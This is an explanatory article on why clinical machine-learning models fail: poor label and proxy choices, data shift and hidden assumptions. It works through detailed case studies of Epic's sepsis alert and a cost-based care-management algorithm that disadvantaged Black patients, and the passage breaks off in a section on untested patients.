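# Why machine-learning projects in healthcare fail: problem framing, data shift and undocumented assumptions

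## What counts as a failure, and how is a clinical prediction model built and judged?

A clinical prediction model is a program that turns a patient's data into an estimate of risk or a suggested diagnosis. Hospitals use them to spot inpatients who are getting worse, to read scans and to decide who gets extra help after discharge. Most recent models use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that an expert wrote. Hospitals now also buy tools based on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise a record or propose a diagnosis. Researchers have developed thousands of machine-learning models for medicine over the past decade. Very few have been tested on new patients or have entered routine care with a measurable effect on outcomes or costs, according to *Why almost all ML models for medicine are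 wrong*, a June 2026 editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues.

### From stored records to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which inpatients will suddenly lose kidney function within the next day. A developer extracts several years of past admissions from the electronic health record, where staff have entered blood pressures, laboratory results and drug orders in order to treat patients and bill for them. The developer then has to decide what the model should predict. The target is what the hospital wants to know about, which here is kidney injury, especially injury that prompt treatment could prevent. The record has no field for this, so the developer uses a value that it does contain, such as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. This recorded value is the label. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody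 records directly, and it misses some cases because a patient whose blood nobody tested will look healthy in the data.

Problem framing means choosing what to predict, for whom, when, and to support which decision. Even when the framing is sensible, the labels may be unreliable, because specialists often disagree about the same scan or tissue sample. Cabitza and colleagues regard the usual assumption that correct, objective labels exist as largely untenable in medicine.

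In training, the program works through most of the past admissions and adjusts its internal numbers until its risk estimates fit the labels closely. The developer then tests it on admissions held back from training. A good result shows that the model works on patients from the same hospital in the same years, but a buyer elsewhere also needs to know whether it works on their patients. External validation, a test on data from institutions that supplied none of the training data, is harder to pass and much rarer. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) at Google Health and DeepMind cited a review of 516 studies of image-reading systems in which only 6% included external validation. They also noted that the vast majority of studies used historical data, and they expected performance to drop on live patients.

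The finished model gives each patient a risk, such as 17%. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the software sends an alert. A nurse sees the alert and calls a doctor, but nothing changes for the patient until the doctor acts, for example by stopping a drug that strains the kidneys or ordering fluids.

### Measuring performance

Developers most often report a model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model ranks about 85 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't show how many alerts a ward will get, and it would stay the same if a fault halved every risk estimate.

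Checking calibration would expose that fault. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. Cabitza and colleagues want developers to check calibration around the thresholds clinicians use, as well as across all patients.

Three further measures apply once the model has a threshold for flagging patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Staff notice this last measure most, because it is how often an alert is right.

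If a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 inpatients, of whom 5% will have the kidney injury, it flags 40 of the 50 patients who will fall ill. It also flags 10% of the 950 who will not, which makes 95 false alerts. So 40 of the 135 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 30%. If the hospital installs the same model on a ward where only 1% of patients will have the injury, the positive predictive value falls to about 7%.

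| Per 1,000 patients | 5% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 7% |
| False alerts for each true one | 2.4 | 12.4 |

The model is the same in both columns, and its AUROC could be too. Whether it is worth having depends on how many false alerts are a fair price for a true one. Decision curve analysis, a method that Kelly and colleagues suggest for relating a model to clinical decisions, turns that price into a formula:

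net benefit = (true alerts ÷ patients) − (false alerts ÷ patients) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk at which clinicians would act. If they would act at 10%, they accept nine false alerts for each true one. The net benefit is then about 0.029 on the ward where 5% of patients are ill, equivalent to 29 true alerts per 1,000 patients with no false ones. On the ward where 1% are ill it is −0.003, so the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off. The result depends on p, which is why Cabitza and colleagues say that thresholds reflect values. They complain that researchers often compute their results at a cut-off of 0.5, which rarely matches any trade-off a clinician would make.

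The example is also optimistic in assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one ward to the next. Kelly and colleagues describe a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity, at one fixed threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets. On the ward where 5% of patients are ill, a specificity of 0.566 would produce about 412 false alerts instead of 95. Measured performance is also subject to chance. If a test set contains only 50 ill patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 67% to 89%, yet researchers usually report such results as single figures without a range.

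### Four kinds of failure

People use the word "failure" for at least four different outcomes, and the evidence for each looks different.

Many models never come into use. Researchers published several hundred prediction models for COVID-19, but systematic reviews found only a handful promising enough for real clinical settings. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), who recount this in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, blame a research culture that rewards technical novelty over effects on patients. But a hospital that tests a poor model and drops it has protected its patients, even though it has spent some money. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that stopping can be the right decision when a system does not work or lacks the resources to run properly.

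Other models turn out to be inaccurate once they are in use. The chest X-ray results show how this can happen. A hospital that used the threshold without checking it on its own patients could have had almost no false alarms or very many, depending on which of the five populations its patients resembled.

A model can also be accurate and still not help. Kelly and colleagues cite a randomised trial of software that interprets cardiotocographs, the traces of a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. The trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies. None of the measures in the table above could have predicted that result, because none covers what happens after an alert. Staff may already know about the problem, have no treatment that changes the outcome, or be too busy to respond.

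Finally, a model can do harm. In the best-known case, an algorithm used past spending as a proxy for health needs, which put Black patients at a further disadvantage. Such a model can predict its label very well, so a developer who checks only how well it does that will see nothing wrong.

### How often do projects fail?

Nobody appears to have measured how often machine-learning projects fail in healthcare. People repeat the claim that 80% or more of AI projects fail, usually without defining failure. Orion Health, which sells health software, presents this claim to healthcare readers as an established fact.

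Most people who quote the figure credit RAND, an American research institute. But RAND's 2024 study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (Ryseff, de Bruhl and Newberry), took it from earlier work rather than measuring it, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* makes clear. A probable origin is a newsletter in the business magazine Fortune, *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, in which Kahn (2022) wrote that business leaders in recent surveys had put the failure rate at between 83% and 92%. Kahn named none of the surveys and used the numbers to introduce a profile of a chief executive whose company sells software for making AI projects pay.

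Two related figures are no better supported. The "85%" comes from a press release in which the market-research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Writers turned this forecast about errors into a finding that 85% of projects fail to deliver, a change that Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* attributes to poetic licence. Orion Health gives another version, that 85% of models fail because of poor data quality. Eight months after the forecast, Gartner published *Survey Finds 70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018), based on 307 online-commerce organisations that were already using or piloting AI. The respondents were judging their own projects, so the 70% deserves no more trust than the 85%, but the contrast suggests how much a reported failure rate depends on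 what was asked.

The third number, that 87% of data-science projects never reach production, entered the scholarly literature through the technology site VentureBeat; *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) quotes it in its opening paragraph. A Thinkpieces blog post, *Confronting the tension between executive pressure for AI integration timelines*, traces it to a 2017 trade-press article that gave no source, method or sample size. A blog is weak evidence, but no better account of the number's origin has turned up.

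RAND's study is more useful on causes. The researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia and identified five recurring causes: a misunderstood or badly communicated problem, a lack of suitable data, a preference for new technology over the problem at hand, weak infrastructure, and tasks too hard for current AI. Some of the details apply readily to hospitals. Interviewees described technical teams that built models to meet a measure of success that did not match the project's purpose. They also described a shopping site that logged which links customers clicked but not which other items were on the screen, so nobody could reconstruct the options customers had chosen from. Health records have the same weakness because they list the tests doctors ordered but seldom the ones they considered and rejected.

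The RAND study gives no basis for estimating how often projects fail, in healthcare or elsewhere. It has no chapter on healthcare, and interviews about why projects fail do not show how often successful projects had the same problems. According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), 84% of RAND's industry interviewees named leadership as the primary cause. This figure counts interviewees, not projects, and Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* adds that most of them were engineers without management roles, who may have been more willing to blame their managers than themselves.

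Surveys of stalled pilots need similar care. In 2025 newspapers reported that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing, based on a report by a group linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, checked the report and found that only 20% of the organisations had piloted a custom tool and 5% had put one into successful use. So one pilot in four succeeded, by the demanding standard of a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit within six months. The 5% figure probably rested on two or three companies out of 52 interviews, and the people who wrote the report were developing or selling the kind of product it recommended. Gartner's later *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* uses a different measure, counting projects that companies abandoned after a proof of concept. In healthcare, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes,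 2026) covers a Google Cloud survey in which nearly 60% of healthcare executives had met integration and deployment challenges. However, Google sells cloud services to hospitals, and a project can meet such challenges without failing.

### Why the known failures are a biased sample

Case collections do not fill the gap, because the way cases are selected leaves out some kinds of failure. For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 failures from a list of more than 800 incidents compiled by journalism professionals. A failure reaches such a list only if outsiders can see it and find it interesting enough to write about. A model that misses one kidney injury in five on a busy ward meets neither condition, because the staff would have missed some of those patients anyway and nobody can see which ones a better model would have caught. The researchers also focused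 on faults in the technology itself and set aside failures of the surrounding organisation, which would exclude a sound model whose alerts nobody had time to answer.

Projects that stop before launch are even harder to find. Chappidi and Singh observe that studies of abandoned AI deal largely with systems that were already in use. The reasons they collected for abandonment include money, staffing, law and changed priorities as well as poor performance. A hospital has little to gain from publishing an account of a model it dropped. Journals are full of models that did well on their developers' own data, but independent tests of those models are scarce. The published record therefore has too many good results from development and too many scandals from use, and too little about the ordinary cases in between. Readers can learn from it how a project fails, sometimes in great detail, but they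 can't use it to estimate how many projects fail.

Three causes recur in the cases that outsiders have been able to examine closely. The first is that the label does not match the clinical decision, so the model predicts something no clinician wanted to know. The second is that the data change between development and use, which researchers call data shift. The third is that the model depends on assumptions that nobody wrote down and so nobody thought to check, about how staff record a value or what they will do when an alert arrives.

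## What went wrong with a widely used sepsis alert?

All three causes of failure affected the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Independent researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2021, so its faults and the attempt to repair them are unusually well documented.

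Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the patient's own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to federal figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% rise in mortality for every hour treatment is delayed. But the early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who has worked on several tests of the model, told the University of Michigan that sepsis is often unclear while it is unfolding, even though it is certain in hindsight. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives managers another reason to want an early warning.

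### How the first version worked

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. It built the first version of the model on pooled data from three health care organisations that it did not name, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report. The model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

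risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are inputs, such as a patient's temperature or a laboratory result, and the b's are weights that the program learns in training. The penalty discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Once Epic had set the weights, they stayed the same in every hospital. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100, and raised an alert when the score reached a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

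Epic labeled a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objected that departments and hospitals bill differently. The choice of onset was a more serious problem, because it made the label a record of what clinicians had noticed. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a hospital most needs an alert for the cases they miss.

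The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order raises the patient's score after the warning would have been useful. This is a form of leakage, the use of information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. A nurse looking at a score of 9 could not tell whether it reflected the patient's condition or a colleague's suspicion.

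### The Michigan test

In 2021 Singh and other researchers at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and found it in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet.

At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, according to a summary of the study by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff who answered only the first alert for each patient would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

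The researchers also found 183 patients whom the alert might have helped, because the model had flagged them and they had not received timely antibiotics. These patients made up 7% of all those with sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* presents the figure as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which is a different and probably much smaller group.

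Epic disputed the results. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company argued that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alerts. This objection is weak because a threshold of 6 lies within Epic's own recommended range, a higher one would have missed even more patients, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis, but this association does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

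### What counts as sepsis?

The two sides disagreed about definitions. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that his team differed from the company over the onset and timing of sepsis. No single test determines whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply one of several sets of rules to the health record.

Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, requires a suspected infection and a worsening of at least two points on a standard organ-function score. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes). SEP-1, which Medicare uses to assess hospitals, combines organ dysfunction with at least two signs of inflammation. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction at about the same time.

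Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern United States. Clinicians could not see the scores, which the researchers compared with each definition.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
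|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

Every row used the same model and patients, but changing the sepsis definition more than doubled the number of cases and moved the AUROC by 0.09. The definition probably affected results for the first version too. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and others that identified sepsis from diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study was done at a different hospital, so the definition may not explain the whole gap between 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63.

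### Why the timing of a test changes the answer

After settling on a definition, a team still has to decide which of a patient's many scores to count. Kamran and colleagues tested the first version of the alert on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, using three cut-off times. For each hospitalisation they took the highest score before the cut-off, because that score determines whether an alert would have appeared by then.

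| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

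Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics for a patient. The model's score jumps at 2:30, triggering an alert, and at 4:00 a laboratory result completes the formal definition of sepsis. The model gets credit for a warning of an hour and a half if the researchers count every score before 4:00, but none if they count only those before 2:00. Only the second result matters to the doctor, who was already treating the patient when the alert appeared.

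By this stricter test the model did no better than chance. Its AUROC fell the most, to 0.53, when the researchers removed only the scores that came after a blood culture order. It fell only slightly, to 0.61, when they instead removed those that came after an order for fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern is consistent with a model that was detecting their suspicions.

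However, the model also had less data early on. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's drop may reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest may reflect the model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour.

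*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) also found that formal definitions lag behind doctors. The study gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and asked when they would treat. The clinicians would have started treatment 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still give doctors no new information. However, the survey used only eight cases, and because all of them were sepsis, it doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated unnecessarily.

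### The first version in other hospitals

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same problem in Houston. The study examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition. It reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. The 14.7% is generous because the calculation leaves out 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but not within those six hours. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%.

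Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. Some of the delay may have come from how the hospitals displayed the alert. If a score crossed the threshold while the patient's chart was closed, the alert didn't appear until someone opened the chart. The alerts were also live throughout the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

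Performance also varied with the kind of hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sicker patients often have abnormal pulses and blood results for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to detect. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may also be rarer. A hospital's mix of patients can also change over time. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts jumped across 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

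### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Epic replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3 and let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, the inputs still include medication administration, and the full details of the model's development are available to Epic's customers.

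*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version. Epic had found AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests; for these figures, the researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic staff. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would flag 60% of patients with sepsis.

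| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

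The new version is clearly better than the old one. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, and the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is a fairer comparison than one with the 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier study covered only patients admitted to hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth the median encounter lasted about five hours, so most were probably emergency visits. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients later admitted from the emergency department.

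The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. They concluded that performance did not drop significantly before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. A measure of the model's precision rose with the lactate cutoff, so that comparison may involve a sicker group of patients.

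Every site in the four-system study had tuned the model to its own records, so the results don't show how it performs at a hospital that installs it as delivered. Local checks are still necessary after tuning, as the thresholds show. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 instead of using 14, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown the mistake.

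Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a patient's visit unless a complete blood count is available, because they are unreliable without one. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients therefore amounts to detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases. The model's usefulness thus depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets the lab result.

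The label is still imperfect. Because Sepsis-3 relies on cultures and antibiotics, a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having it. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who needs neither, and the record may then show a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when hospitals switched to the new version, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. But all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts, so the same effect may have distorted the earlier rates.

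### Counting patients or counting alerts

At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about one in eight, yet staff would have had to handle 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. The figures differ because the model was scored in two ways. An encounter-level test scores each visit or stay once, by whether the model flagged the patient at any point before sepsis began. A prediction-level test scores every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within a set period.

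If a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert counts as a success with three days' warning in an encounter-level test, but as a false alert in a prediction-level test with a 12-hour window. The encounter-level result is useful to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay. A nurse deciding whether to interrupt a doctor needs the prediction-level result, which is much less encouraging. With a four-hour window, Wong and colleagues found that staff would need to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each case of sepsis.

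*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the second version of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system in Massachusetts. The AUROC fell from 0.86 per patient to 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

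Part of the difference comes from how the per-patient method selects scores. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so any earlier false alerts for those patients were not counted. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alert. The per-prediction figure also depends on how it is calculated. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance hour by hour and averaged the results, which may partly explain why their 0.62 is lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 in the four-system study with a 12-hour window.

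Hospitals often try to limit the interruptions by silencing further alerts for some hours after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. They found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. In the Tufts data, the same rule reduced the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. A false alert soon after arrival could silence a correct one a few hours later, when the patient was developing sepsis. A hospital will miss this problem if it tests the scores without the silencing rule.

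None of these tests measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of one study, by Cull and others, that suggests Epic's model may help patients. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. But the study identified patients through billing codes. If the alert led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if the alert saved nobody. Kamran and colleagues cite another group that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Some other sepsis systems have reported benefits, but those results do not apply to Epic's. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

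## How does a project end up predicting the wrong thing?

Epic trained its first sepsis model on billing codes because no hospital records when sepsis begins. Most projects similarly substitute something that is recorded for what they want to predict. The substitution takes several steps, and an error in any of them can produce a model that predicts something no clinician needs to know.

### From goal to label

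For example, a programme might offer nurses' visits and extra appointments to people with several chronic illnesses, to keep them well and out of hospital. It has few places, so its managers want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. They assume that these are the sickest patients, so they take need for care as the target. The developers might then choose the cost of care as the proxy, and the total of each patient's insurance claims for one year as the label.

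Each step can go wrong separately. The goal may not call for a prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations often use models to ration a scarce service when expanding the service might do more good. The sickest patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help, in which case need is the wrong target. Cost depends on how easily people can get care as well as on how ill they are. Codes in the claims may also be wrong or missing.

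Random errors in the labels do less damage than they seem to. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that they raise a model's measured error even if its real performance is no worse, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. Systematic errors, such as underdiagnosis in one group of patients, can make a model look better than it is. The model learns the error, and because the test data contain the same error, repeating it counts as correct.

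### The algorithm that used cost for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for programmes like the one above. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

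The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The researchers link this gap of 0.6 percentage points to a 30% difference in mortality.

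The score did, however, predict spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked calibration by race against the cost label would have found little wrong. But cost was related to illness differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including transport, childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

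Even a perfect forecast of cost can produce this result. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 patients each and exactly the same illnesses, but hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition in group A and $1,500 in group B. A programme has 120 places.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, A | Cost per patient, B | Places by cost (A / B) | Places by need (A / B) |
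|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | $12,000 | $9,000 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 5 | 40 | $10,000 | $7,500 | 40 / 0 | 40 / 40 |
| 4 | 60 | $8,000 | $6,000 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 or fewer | 880 | $6,000 or less | $4,500 or less | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total places | | | | 100 / 20 | 60 / 60 |

Ranking by need gives each group 60 places. Ranking by cost gives group A 100 places and group B 20, because 40 people in group B with five conditions lose their places to 40 people in group A with four. The cost model has predicted its label without error. It doesn't need group membership as an input, since last year's spending already reflects the difference between the groups.

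At the hospital, Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment. To measure the effect of the gap in health, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%. This figure measures the disparity, but a better algorithm would not necessarily reach it. The simulation used conditions recorded during the year that the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm could have known in advance. The simulation also never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient.

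The researchers' other experiment gives a better idea of what retraining can do. They trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. Avoidable cost means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
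|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in predictive performance, so a team that chose between them on accuracy alone could easily have picked the one trained on total cost. Even the chronic-conditions label probably understates Black patients' needs, because a condition enters the record only after a clinician has diagnosed it, and Black patients at this hospital had fewer outpatient visits.

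Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. However, this result only covers scores, and the researchers had not yet tested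 whether patients received better care.

### When cost is the right target

An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict what its members will cost, so cost is the target itself, not a proxy. Cost is also a defensible target for a care programme meant partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable on those grounds. Cost was also the industry's standard choice. The Society of Actuaries used it to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms.

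But the evidence the researchers cite suggests that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending more on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better prediction target for such a programme than total cost.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measure is adequate only for a particular use. It also argues that a conventional validity check, which tests whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, would have approved cost as a measure of illness, and that ethics reviewers should therefore separately ask whether the data truthfully represent patients. This seems to underrate validity checks. Obermeyer and colleagues explained the disparity by comparing cost with illness within each racial group, which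 is itself a validity check.

### Patients whom nobody tested

A label can mislead even when a project has chosen the right disease to predict. Many labels come from laboratory or diagnostic tests, which clinicians order only for some patients, and developers often count everyone else as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, found this practice in models for sepsis and for infections that patients catch in hospital. It amounts to a simple rule:

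recorded label = true condition × tested

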